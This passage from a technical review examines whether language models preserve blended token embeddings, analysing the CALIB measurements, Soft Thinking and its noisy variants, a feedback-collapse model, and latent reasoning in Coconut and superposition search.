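The drafts suggest that the blends were usable. The best of three drafts had an average perplexity of 4.6, compared with 5.2 for a single text from a standard sampling method. But a separate model based on word counts helped keep each draft coherent, and the alternatives were often near-synonyms. In one example, the Titanic either "struck" or "hit" an iceberg, so the same words could follow in both drafts.

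### How much of a mixture survives in the hidden vector

Backour compares each blend with its components. The test has 1,000 questions about properties such as colour, speed and weight, each with an empty slot, as in "In one word, is [_] fast or slow?" A blend of two words, such as "rocket" and "turtle", fills the slot. Backour kept only questions for which the trained models gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.5 when either word filled the slot alone.

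If w is the weight of "rocket" in the blend, h(w) is the hidden vector that results, so h(1) belongs to pure "rocket" and h(0) to pure "turtle". The recovered mixture weight measures how far h(w) lies along the line from one to the other:

α(w) = ⟨h(w) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product. If a blend with 70% "rocket" ends up 70% of the way along the line, α is 0.7 and the network has preserved the mixture. If it ends up 98% of the way along, the network has treated the blend almost as pure "rocket".

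The CALIB score averages the error over different weights:

CALIB = 1 − (mean of |α(w) − w|) / Z

The constant Z scales the result so that perfect preservation scores 1 and a hard switch from one word to the other at w = 0.5 scores 0. Despite its name, the score does not measure calibration in the usual sense of comparing probabilities with frequencies.

Backour computed it for trained models and for five randomly initialised networks of the same architecture. These are the scores at different depths:

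| Depth | Qwen3.5-4B, trained | Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | Gemma-4-E4B-it, trained | Gemma-4-E4B-it, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.820 | 0.696 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| 12.5% | 0.678 | 0.837 | 0.651 | 0.854 |
| 25% | 0.507 | 0.873 | 0.385 | 0.860 |
| 50% | 0.464 | 0.824 | 0.539 | 0.825 |
| 75% | 0.391 | 0.774 | 0.461 | 0.790 |
| Final layer | 0.332 | 0.732 | 0.475 | 0.765 |

If the weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Z is 0.25. A final score of 0.332 then means the recovered weight is off by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 in the untrained copies of Qwen3.5-4B.

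This control is more informative than the one for Pythia-1B. α depends on where the blend lies relative to its own two endpoints, so an untrained network does not score well just because its output is nearly uniform. The untrained networks also fall short of 1, so the architecture causes some of the distortion, but training adds considerably more.

Most of that distortion arises long before the final layers. In Qwen3.5-4B, the score falls from 1 to 0.507 in the first quarter of the network, which is about three quarters of the total loss. It falls by only 0.059 over the last quarter, compared with 0.042 in the untrained copies. Gemma's score is lowest at 25% depth and partly recovers afterwards, so the later layers must have had access to information about the mixture that the score at 25% did not reflect. Neither pattern fits a network that keeps the mixture intact until its last layers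 and then commits to one token.

Larger models preserve mixtures less well:

| Model | Trained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 | 0.481 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.475 | 0.765 | 0.290 |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 0.227 | 0.581 | 0.354 |
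| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.160 | 0.569 | 0.409 |

Part of this trend comes from the architecture, since the untrained scores also fall as the networks grow. Between the smallest and largest Qwen models, the trained score drops by 0.50 and the untrained score by 0.21.

A network with a low score may still retain information about the mixture. Suppose blends with 60%, 70% and 80% "rocket" have recovered weights of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The score is low, but the three vectors are different, and a later layer could in principle distinguish them. The recovered weight also leaves out any part of the vector that lies off the line between the two endpoints.

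### From a mixed vector to a single answer

Backour's colour test measures the output rather than the hidden vector. The 50/25/25 blend of "blood", "grass" and "sky" produced "red" with 99.5% probability. If each word alone predicts its own colour with near certainty, the weighted average of the three predictions has an entropy of about 1.04 nats. A distribution with 99.5% on "red" and the rest on one other colour has an entropy of only 0.03 nats. Compared with the average, the output has effectively lost two of its three candidates.

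Backour repeated the test with 325 mixtures of three words in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. Nearly all of them produced an almost pure colour, and the answer changed from one colour to another at narrow boundaries.

Even so, the hidden vector could be less one-sided than the answer. If the final vector were an exact weighted average of its components, the logits would be the same weighted average of the components' logits, but the probabilities would not average this way. Softmax would combine the components' probabilities into a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them rather than adding them.

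Suppose each word alone gives its own colour a logit 12 higher than those of the other two colours. In the 50/25/25 blend, this advantage shrinks to 6 for "red" and 3 each for "green" and "blue". "Red" is then e³, or about 20, times as likely as either of the others, so its probability is 0.91 instead of 0.5. The hidden vector preserves the mixture exactly, and only the output step makes the answer look nearly certain. Backour then models what happens when such outputs become the next input.

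The same effect could lower the entropy of Pythia-1B's predictions for random blends. A network's output can therefore fail to match the benchmark of averaged predictions even when its hidden vector still contains every candidate.

### Separating pretraining from post-training

Backour compares models that have gone through both pretraining and post-training with controls that have gone through neither, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of next-token pretraining. The suffix "-it" in the Gemma names stands for instruction-tuned, and the prompts use a chat format that closes the model's reasoning block before the answer. Backour acknowledges that the comparison does not identify which aspects of training cause the distortion.

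Better evidence on this point comes from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B from the pretraining run. Instead of blending embeddings, they took the vectors A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer and moved gradually from one to the other. At each step they ran the rest of the network and measured how far the final vector had moved:

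d(t) = ‖F(A) − F(A + t(B − A))‖

Here F is the remaining layers, and t goes from 0 to 1. If d grows in proportion to t, the network's output changes smoothly with the mixture. If d stays almost flat, jumps, and then flattens again, the network treats most mixtures as one prompt or the other.

For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the typical curve was close to a straight line in randomly initialised models and became steeper in the middle during training. The sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B, and larger models generally had sharper steps. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

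These are the step-like responses that Backour found, and here they develop during pretraining. Together, the two studies are good evidence that pretraining teaches networks to push mixtures towards one of their components. They do not show that one-hot targets are the reason, because a trained network differs from a random one in everything it has learned, including grammar and facts. Testing the effect of the targets would require training two networks on the same contexts, one with sampled next tokens as targets and the other with full distributions, and giving both the same blends. Zucchet and colleagues trained networks in both ways in their study of ambiguous contexts, but they did not test blends.

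The steps also depend on which prompts are mixed. In Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues found a sharp jump between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as its last word. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was nearly linear. They suggest that similar prompts lie in the same stable region, where small changes to the vector have little effect on the output. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because these models distinguish closely related prompts more precisely.

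### What else changes during pretraining

The timing of the entropy fall could help identify its cause. If most of it occurs in the first few thousand of Pythia-1B's 143,000 training steps, token frequencies and common word pairs may be enough to explain it. If the fall continues much later, it would fit better with the growing sharpness of stable regions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe the fall as gradual but do not separate these two possible causes.

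In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that next-token entropy in OLMo-1B decreased throughout pretraining on ordinary text. The model's attention over earlier tokens also became less spread out, quickly at first and then more slowly. A fall that continues throughout training is therefore normal and not specific to blends.

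They also measured what they call knowledge entropy, which shows how evenly a model uses the neurons in its feed-forward networks. It fell in every layer, and most in the last one. The measure averages each neuron's activity over all tokens before computing the entropy. If one token activates only neuron A and another only neuron B, the average is an even split with high entropy, even though each token activated a single neuron. A low value therefore means that the model relies on the same neurons across many tokens. This isn't direct evidence of late commitment, because it doesn't show that any one prediction has fewer candidates.

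Predictions within a text also grow more distinct from one another during training. In Pythia-160M, Viswanathan and Park compared the average entropy of the predictions within a prompt with the entropy of their average, and found that the gap widened. The same gap separates a faithful blend from one of its components, so a blend of different tokens should have more entropy to lose late in training than early on.

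Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured how many directions the last-layer vectors of different texts effectively use in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. In OLMo-2 and Pythia models, this number dropped quickly at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold and later shrank again. The intermediate layers went through the same three phases. If entropy on blends falls steadily across the same period, vectors crowding into fewer directions cannot fully explain the fall, because they spread out for part of that time.

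## Blended tokens fed back during reasoning

A model that reasons with blended tokens receives a new blend at every step, made from its previous prediction, so small distortions can build up over thousands of steps. Experiments with this kind of reasoning test whether blends help a model solve real problems, which makes them the closest to what Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach wanted to explain.

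### How Soft Thinking works

Zhang and colleagues' Soft Thinking method weights the tokens in each blend by the probabilities the model has just predicted. It keeps only the most probable tokens, such as the top 15, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. When the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most probable token, the model returns to ordinary generation to write its answer.

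The hope is that one chain of blends can stand in for many chains of words. The exact probability of an answer y to a question x is an average over all possible first reasoning tokens t, and over all later tokens in the same way:

p(y | x) = Σ p(t | x) p(y | x, t)

Zhang and colleagues replace this average of outputs with the output for an average input, and repeat the step for each later token:

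p(y | x) ≈ p(y | x, Σ p(t | x) t)

The two sides are equal if the output depends linearly on the blended token, but nothing in training ensures that it does.

A chain of blends also doesn't record which tokens belong together. Suppose "green tea" and "black coffee" are equally likely continuations. Soft Thinking feeds in an even blend of "green" and "black", then an even blend of "tea" and "coffee". It would feed in the same two blends if the likely continuations were instead "green coffee" and "black tea". The model would have to work out the right pairs from the rest of the text.

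Models never see blended tokens in training, so feeding back a long chain of blends can lead to endless repetition. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once entropy has stayed below a threshold for a set number of steps.

### Entropy and similarity in QwQ-32B

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Soft Thinking mainly on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers. They had it solve each problem twice, once with blends and once with ordinary tokens, and applied the logit lens at five layers every 50 steps. The two entropy profiles were nearly identical, high in the early and middle layers and close to zero at the end. The researchers argue that a model holding several candidates should have shown higher entropy with blends.

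However, the blends contained little uncertainty. The entropy of their weights averaged 0.18 nats, about the same as for a 96/4 split between two tokens. Even a model that averaged the separate predictions perfectly would therefore gain at most 0.18 nats of entropy on average, on a scale that goes up to 11.9. We should expect near-identical profiles whether or not the model preserves its blends.

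The two solutions could also differ in content, so the researchers ran a second test, replacing a single blend with its top-ranked token and keeping everything before it unchanged. The hidden vectors with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, which is again compatible with perfect preservation. If two tokens lead to equally long vectors at right angles, their 96/4 weighted average has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the first. More even blends would lower the average similarity, but it would still be 0.992 if one step in ten had a 70/30 blend and the others had no uncertainty.

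These tests show that Soft Thinking in QwQ-32B is usually almost the same as feeding back the top-ranked token, but not how the model would handle a blend with more even weights. The weights may be uneven partly because of the temperature setting, which divides the logits by 0.6. If that setting also applied to the blends, it turned a 70/30 prediction into an 80/20 blend before the model received it.

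After the replacement, the KL divergence between the two lens predictions fell to about 0.0001 in the middle layers, then rose again at the last layer. Because the inputs differed in only one token, any difference in the final prediction must have passed through that token's vector at every layer. The middle layers therefore kept some information about the blend in a form that the logit lens barely detected.

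According to the captions of the main entropy and KL plots, the plots use 500 problems from the benchmark MATH500, but according to an appendix, they use five selected problems. The appendix also includes results for complete benchmarks, so the conclusion does not depend on those five. However, the experiments cover only the beginning of many solutions, because the recorded chains stop at 2,048 tokens, while QwQ-32B's solutions average about 4,300 tokens on MATH500 and 13,400 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

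The researchers also blended up to 15 top-ranked tokens equally, and the middle layers again treated the blend almost like the top token alone. This avoids the uneven weights but can give implausible tokens as much weight as the top one. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, most of the other 14 are poor continuations, and discounting them would be a sensible use of context. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats two plausible candidates.

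### Comparing the top two tokens

Wu and colleagues, in their work on single-threaded reasoning, collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on AIME problems. For each step, they ran the model on the blend, on its top-ranked token alone and on its second-ranked token alone. They then compared the blend's prediction with each of the other two using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when two distributions have no tokens in common.

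The blend's divergence from the top token was mostly close to zero, while its divergence from the second token was often close to the maximum. But these blends used the model's own weights, so most were probably very uneven. With weights of 96/4, even a faithful average would be much closer to the top token.

To get around this, Wu and colleagues chose steps where the top two tokens led to clearly different predictions, and set the weights to 60/40 themselves. At each layer, they took the lens's top ten tokens for the blend and counted how many were among the top five for each token alone. Both counts rose over the first two or three layers. After that, the overlap with the first token rose steadily until the blend's list contained all five of the first token's predictions, while the overlap with the second fell. It did not reach zero because the two top-five lists shared some tokens.

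This is stronger evidence of a collapse, because a 60/40 average of two predictions should keep most of both lists in its top ten. But it doesn't prove that the second token has disappeared from the hidden vector. Suppose one word has a logit of 12 after the first token and 0 after the second, another has 0 and 12, and common words such as "the" have 6 after either. If the network averaged the logits exactly, the first word would get 7.2, the second 4.8 and the common words 6. Common words could then push the second word out of the top ten even though the vector contained both tokens in the right proportions.

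Fu and Luo (2026) found a milder effect in Qwen3-8B in *SeLaR*. They chose 200 uncertain steps, where the top token was less than twice as probable as the second, and blended the top three tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities. They then compared the blend's top ten predicted tokens with the top ten for each token alone. From the early to the late layers, the overlap with the first token's top ten rose from about 0.45 to 0.73, while the overlap with the second's stayed near 0.40. To know how much of the second token survived, we would also need the overlap between the first and second tokens' separate top tens. If those share four tokens, an overlap of 0.40 could mean that nothing specific to the second token is left.

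### Early loss and late commitment

In QwQ-32B, the difference between a blend and its top token was already very small in the middle layers, where the entropy of the next-token prediction was still high. The network was therefore processing the input almost like a single token long before its prediction narrowed to a single output. In the 60/40 experiment, too, the second token began to weaken relative to the first after the first few layers.

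Commitment in the last layers cannot explain a collapse that happens in earlier layers. It could still affect the next step, because a sharp final distribution puts most of the next blend's weight on one token. The collapse and the sharp output can therefore reinforce each other, but they need separate explanations.

It is also hard to tell from these models alone whether pretraining causes either effect. Of the three models in Wu and colleagues' accuracy tests, QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B went through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from the output of a model that had. This training could have made both the outputs and the blends less varied.

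The effect also appears without reinforcement learning. In the base model Qwen2-1.5B, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found an even higher cosine similarity (0.998) and even lower entropy in the weights (0.10 nats). But a small base model may repeat itself when it writes up to 2,048 tokens, which would also lower entropy, so the comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made QwQ-32B more or less certain.

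### Accuracy with blends

Zhang and colleagues reported that Soft Thinking raised QwQ-32B's average score on four mathematics and science benchmarks from 83.8% to 86.3% and shortened its reasoning by 11.6%. Most of the gain in score came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where the score rose from 76.9% to 83.3%, a difference of about two problems.

The gain is less convincing than it looks. Zhang and colleagues reported the best results from 16 combinations of Cold Stop settings, but compared them with a baseline averaged over 16 random samples. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the same model solved 24 problems, only one fewer than with Soft Thinking. Without Cold Stop, Soft Thinking solved 22, below the sampling baseline.

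Other groups found no benefit from the basic method. In tests by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, QwQ-32B scored 97.1% on MATH500 with ordinary tokens and 96.5% to 96.8% with probability-weighted blends. On AIME 2024, it scored 77.3% with ordinary tokens and about 76% with blends. Fu and Luo report that three sizes of Qwen3 scored 2 to 3.5 points lower on average with blends than with sampling. The table shows Wu and colleagues' average scores across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, recalculated because three of the published averages do not match the individual results.

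| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens, greedy | 71.6 | 82.6 | 76.8 |
| Ordinary tokens, sampled | 78.5 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| Soft Thinking | 71.5 | 80.1 | 79.2 |
| Soft Thinking with Dirichlet noise | 78.4 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise | 79.6 | 83.6 | 84.6 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to the model following the top token. If the model mostly ignores the rest of the blend, Soft Thinking turns into greedy decoding, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text. As evidence, they joined the top tokens of successive blends into a text and found that it was much more similar to the greedy text than the sampled text was. The similarity declined as the text went on, which they take as a sign that the other tokens sometimes change the course of the reasoning.

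Equal blends give further evidence that the other tokens have some effect. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave QwQ-32B equal blends of its top three tokens throughout a solution, its accuracy on MATH500 fell to 94.0% and its average length rose to about 5,400 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the top five embeddings, the model they tested solved only 2 of 30 problems on AIME 2024. If a blend acted exactly like its top token, equal weights should have done no worse than greedy decoding. The effect of the other tokens may be too small to notice in one step but large enough to derail a solution after thousands of steps.

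### Adding Gumbel noise

If greedy behaviour is the problem, randomness should help. Wu and colleagues developed a variant called Stochastic Soft Thinking, which changes the weights of each blend at random. Their most successful version adds a random number g(v) from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability:

w(v) = exp((log p(v) + g(v)) / τ) / Σ exp((log p(u) + g(u)) / τ)

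They set the temperature τ to 0.5. Suppose "tea" has a probability of 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 1.5. The weights then become 0.29 for "tea" and 0.71 for "coffee", so the less likely word gets the larger weight in this blend.

With Gumbel noise, each token's chance of ranking first equals its original probability, so "coffee" would lead in 30% of draws in this example. If the model follows the leading token, the method works much like ordinary sampling, with some of the other tokens mixed in. This would explain why noise recovers the accuracy lost to Soft Thinking, even if the model does not explore several paths at once.

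Gumbel noise also scored 1 to 1.6 points higher than ordinary sampling, which may reflect a benefit from the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues chose the temperature after trying seven values, so some of the gain could come from tuning. Dirichlet noise, which draws random weights scattered around the model's probabilities, did not clearly beat sampling. It either put nearly all the weight on one token or stayed close to the original blend.

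Wu and colleagues also gave base Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, up to 32 attempts at each MATH500 problem. For every number of attempts tested, the models solved more problems with Gumbel-noised blends than with ordinary tokens. This suggests that noisy blends make separate attempts more varied, which is different from holding several candidates within one attempt. The probability density of each noisy blend is known, so developers can also use these blends in reinforcement learning, as *SofT-GRPO* (2025) proposes.

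Wu and colleagues attribute single-threaded reasoning to both the transformer architecture and next-token training, though they did not test either cause. They suggest pretraining models to predict several tokens at a time.

### How feedback alone can cause a collapse

A blend can collapse even if the network does not distort it. Averaging logits produces a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, and Backour shows what happens when the result sets the weights of the next blend.

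Take a blend with weight w on token A and 1 − w on token B. Each token suggests its own continuation. Let D(A) be the log-odds of A's continuation over B's when the model receives A alone, and D(B) the same log-odds when it receives B alone. If the logits average perfectly, the log-odds for the blend are

w D(A) + (1 − w) D(B)

To make the formula symmetrical, Backour replaces w with u = 2w − 1, which is 1 for pure A, 0 for an even blend and −1 for pure B. The log-odds then become b + Lu, where

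L = (D(A) − D(B)) / 2

b = (D(A) + D(B)) / 2

The coupling L measures how differently the two tokens rank the continuations, and b is a preference for one continuation that both tokens share. Softmax turns the log-odds into a new weight, and in terms of u the result is

u' = tanh((b + Lu) / 2)

Near an even blend with b = 0, each step multiplies u by about L/2, so the imbalance grows if L is above 2 and shrinks if L is below 2. The following table shows the weight on A for a blend that starts at 70/30, with b = 0 and L constant.

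| Coupling L | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.9997 |

With L = 4, a 70/30 blend becomes 83/17, then 93/7, then 97/3, and settles at about 98/2. With L = 1, the same blend becomes 60/40, then 55/45, then 52/48. It still contains both tokens, but it loses the information about which was more likely, because a blend that starts at 30/70 also ends up near 50/50.

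The threshold is easy to exceed. With b = 0, a coupling of 2 means each token makes its own continuation more likely than the other's by 88% to 12%. If writers followed "tea" with "leaves" rather than "beans" 98% of the time, and "coffee" with "beans" rather than "leaves" just as often, a perfectly calibrated model would have a coupling of 3.9. Given a 70/30 blend of "tea" and "coffee", a model that averaged the logits exactly would produce new weights of 83/17, whereas averaging the probabilities would give 69/31.

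This kind of collapse can occur even if the model is no more certain than its training text warrants. It depends on training, because an untrained network makes nearly the same prediction after any token and so has a coupling close to zero. But the model only has to learn which words go together, and one-hot targets need not have biased it towards a single token.

In a real chain of thought, L changes from step to step. Backour proves that the conclusion still holds if b is zero and L stays on one side of the threshold. If L never falls below some value above 2, the leading token keeps its lead, and the imbalance eventually becomes at least as large as it would with L fixed at that value. If L never exceeds some value below 2, all blends converge to 50/50. If L never exceeds 1, for example, u at least halves at every step. A persistent preference b can keep the weights away from 50/50, but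 the influence of the original blend still disappears.

### Measured couplings

Backour measured L and b in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, starting from the 1,000 word pairs used to test how well networks preserve mixtures. Each model ran on the two words in a pair separately, extending each with its most probable continuation for 50 steps. Backour averaged the two paths' logits outside the network, so that softmax was the only source of distortion in the blend.

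The median coupling was above 2 at most steps in both models, and b was much smaller. Blends that began just above or below 50/50 quickly moved to opposite extremes. This supports the explanation for pairs of clearly different words, such as "rocket" and "turtle". But many uncertain steps in ordinary reasoning are choices between near-synonyms or punctuation marks, where the coupling may be much lower.

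Backour then divided the measured couplings by a range of temperatures and recalculated the paths of blends that started at 75/25 and 25/75. The blends moved apart towards opposite tokens when the resulting couplings were well above 2, and both approached 50/50 when the couplings were well below 2. The change occurred near 2, as predicted. This step reused the recorded couplings without rerunning the models, so it mainly shows that the threshold still holds when L varies. The more important empirical result is that the original couplings were above the threshold.

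The sweep also shows why a single temperature cannot solve the problem. A high temperature prevents one token from dominating but makes different blends indistinguishable, and the best value changes with the text. For blends of K tokens, Backour proves that a perfect correction can require up to K − 1 separate numbers that depend on the context.

Backour's comparison with untrained networks shows that trained ones distort blends internally, well before softmax produces probabilities. The feedback effect doesn't explain this early loss. It would add to the distortion, and would remain even if developers trained a network to preserve blends perfectly.

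### Mixture of Inputs

Some methods try to make blends useful without further training. Mixture of Inputs, which Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, introduced, first samples a token in the ordinary way and then adds some of the rest of the distribution:

w(v) = (H p(v) + (β + 1 − H) y(v)) / (β + 1)

Here y(v) is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, β controls how much weight the sampled token gets, and H is the prediction's entropy divided by the maximum possible entropy.

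Zhuang and colleagues tested four models on four benchmarks and found an average gain of 1.8 points over ordinary sampling. Feeding back the plain probability-weighted blend lowered the average score of three models, including QwQ-32B, which fell from 72.9% to 61.0%. Gemma-3-27B gained 1.3 points.

Mixture of Inputs hardly blends tokens, so its success is not good evidence that models can follow several paths. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a 60/40 split between "tea" and "coffee" has a normalised entropy H of only 0.06. If the model samples "tea" and β is 1, "tea" gets a weight of 0.99 and "coffee" 0.01. Because the sampled token dominates, the method avoids greedy decoding much as Gumbel noise does.

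Tuning may also account for some of the gain. On two benchmarks, the researchers reported the best of 72 settings for Mixture of Inputs and the best of 12 for ordinary sampling, which has no β to adjust. On the other two, they used one fixed setting and still found an average gain of about 1.3 points. A very small amount of the alternative tokens may help, but the experiments don't show how.

### SeLaR

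Fu and Luo's method, SeLaR, uses blends only when the model is uncertain. At each step, it calculates the entropy of the top three tokens and divides it by its maximum, log 3. If the result is above a threshold, the model receives a blend of the three tokens; otherwise, it receives an ordinary sampled token. In Qwen3-8B, 6% to 14% of steps exceeded the threshold, depending on the benchmark.

Fu and Luo also push each blend away from the embedding of its top token:

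ẽ = e + H (e − e(top))

where e is the original blend and H is again the normalised entropy. This push is larger than it sounds. For a blend with weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, H is 0.94, and the new weights are 0.03, 0.58 and 0.39. The top token has almost vanished, and the second now leads. When the three probabilities are closer together, the top token's weight can even become negative.

With the push, the blend's overlap with the second token's predictions in the late layers of Qwen3-8B rose from about 0.40 to 0.60, and its overlap with the first token's predictions fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Fu and Luo conclude that the model now keeps several paths open rather than simply switching to the second token, since a switch would have swapped the two original values. But the weights favour the second token after the push, and they again do not report the overlap between the two tokens' separate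 predictions. The result could therefore reflect a partial switch combined with predictions that the two tokens share.

The push was essential for accuracy. Without it, Qwen3-8B averaged 75.7% over five benchmarks, versus 79.7% for ordinary sampling and 76.0% for greedy decoding. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation. If the model follows the top token of each blend, blending only at uncertain steps amounts to greedy decoding at the steps where sampling could have mattered.

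The full method reached 83.6%. All of the improvement over sampling came from solving six more of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025, while scores on the other three benchmarks barely changed or fell slightly. Fu and Luo also chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, based on the scores on that benchmark. With a threshold of 0.5 for all five, the average was 80.9%, and with 0.7 it was 77.1%, lower than with ordinary sampling.

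## Models trained to reason in hidden states

The experiments with blends gave pretrained models a kind of input they had never learned to use. Several groups have instead trained models to reason in vectors, starting from a pretrained model or from random weights. If pretraining stops models from carrying several candidates, these experiments should show whether more training can restore the ability, and whether models without pretraining have it.

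### How Coconut works

In Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, a model switches between writing text and latent reasoning, in which it uses its last hidden vector as the next input. This vector has already gone through the final normalisation. One special token marks the start of latent reasoning and another marks its end.

The training data are problems with written solutions. In the first stage, a pretrained GPT-2 learns to write out the full solution. In the second stage, one or more latent steps replace the first written step, and each later stage replaces one more written step. By the end, only the question, the latent steps and the answer remain. Without this gradual curriculum, the method did no better than training on questions and answers alone.

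The loss is the usual cross-entropy, but it covers only the text after the latent steps. The vectors have no targets of their own and are shaped only by gradients flowing back from that text, so a vector could in principle hold several candidates if that helps predict the rest of the solution.

Hao and colleagues designed a task called ProsQA to reward keeping several options open. In a short example with invented words from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, Rex is a dax, all daxes are both wugs and zugs, and all wugs are blickets. The model is asked whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The statements form a network of one-way links, and the model has to work out which of the two answers can be reached from Rex. A model that reasons in writing must choose between "wug" and "zug" before it knows which one leads to the answer, while a model that reasons in hidden states could hold both in one vector.

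To see what the vectors contained, Hao and colleagues ended latent reasoning early and recorded the probabilities of the next written concept. In one problem, "lempus" had the highest probability, 0.33, after the first latent step. After the second, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87, although it follows from "grimpus", not "lempus". A greedy search would have continued from "lempus", so they compare the process to breadth-first search, which follows all branches in parallel.

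Another possible explanation is that the second step simply gave the model more computation to find the answer, since it can still read the whole question through attention at each step. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, at least for ProsQA. The table also includes GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Training of GPT-2 | ProsQA accuracy (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 76.7 | 16.5 |
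| Written reasoning | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Same curriculum, fixed pause tokens instead of vectors | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Same curriculum, no latent steps | 95.5 | 21.6 |

On ProsQA, nearly all of the gain over written reasoning comes from the training curriculum, since a model that went through the same stages without latent steps scored only 1.5 points lower. On GSM8K the latent vectors do matter, since replacing them with the same pause token at every step lowers the score by 10 points. When Hao and colleagues decoded the first vector in a mathematics problem, it often corresponded to intermediate results of the calculation. A vector can hold these useful results without also holding rival candidates.

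### A vector that holds a search frontier

Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can search in superposition by giving explicit weights for the network. The prompt lists every link as a source, a target and a marker token. The first layer copies each link's source and target into its marker's vector. In the second layer, the current latent vector attends strongly to each marker whose source it already contains, and attention adds that marker's target to the vector. A feed-forward network then removes weak traces of other tokens and gives the remaining tokens equal weight.

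After c steps, the vector is

t(c) = (1/√n) Σ e(v)

where the sum runs over the n points that can be reached within c steps, and e(v) is the embedding of point v. In the example with Rex, the vector starts as the embedding of "Rex". After one step it contains "Rex" and "dax", after two also "wug" and "zug", and after three also "blicket". The model then checks which of the two possible answers is in the vector. It never has to choose between "wug" and "zug".

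The construction needs embeddings at right angles to each other, so that adding one point doesn't look like adding part of another. It also reserves separate space for sources and targets. With a vocabulary of 40 tokens, it needs at least 120 dimensions, plus some for position. Zhu and colleagues note that a real network could fit the same information into fewer dimensions.

They also trained a two-layer network from scratch on a version of ProsQA in which each concept is a single token. Reasoning in latent vectors, the network solved nearly all the problems. With written reasoning, the same network solved about 75% and a 12-layer network solved 83%. The latent vectors were more similar to the embeddings of reachable points than to those of unreachable ones, as the construction predicts.

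The weights were uneven, unlike in the construction. In the first step, attention scores averaged 2.12 for links starting at the edge of the search and 2.54 for links on the correct path. By the fourth step, the averages were 0.61 and 2.23. The model therefore held several candidates at first and increasingly favoured the correct one.

### Why gradient descent can find this solution

Training showed the network only one correct path per problem, so it is not obvious why the network learned to keep the others. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Emergence of Superposition* with a simplified model whose first layer already copies sources and targets correctly. They track a single number, μ, which measures how strongly the latent vector attends to links whose source it contains.

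If μ is zero, the links have no effect. If μ is very large, points with many incoming links get nearly all the probability. Suppose two of the points already reached link to "wug" and one links to "zug". The logit of "wug" is then higher by an amount proportional to μ. A difference of 1 makes "wug" 2.7 times as likely as "zug", while a difference of 10 makes it 22,000 times as likely, which would effectively remove "zug".

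The loss at each stage is cross-entropy with a one-hot target, the next point on the demonstrated path. Under this loss, μ changes at a rate proportional to

d* − F(μ)

where d* is the number of links from points already reached to the demonstrated point, and F(μ) is the average of that number under the model's own prediction. Growth stops when the two are equal. This happens at a finite μ whenever some other point has more incoming links than the demonstrated one, so the alternatives keep some of the probability.

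The same kind of balance keeps an ordinary language model's prediction at 70/30 when the text is split 70/30 between two options. A one-hot target doesn't force the model to commit to one option if the model hasn't learned to use anything that predicts which one the demonstration will follow. But if the demonstrated point always has the most incoming links, μ grows without limit.

A loss that gives credit for any reachable point makes μ grow without limit, even though it seems to encourage a broader search. In a two-layer network, the difference in attention logits between links at the edge of the search and all other links levelled off at about 60 with the one-path loss, but kept rising with a variant of the any-reachable-point loss. This supports the theory on how μ behaves, but it doesn't measure how evenly the model treats the links at the edge. The theory assumes a simplified form of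 attention and orthogonal embeddings, so it can't be applied directly to a large pretrained model.

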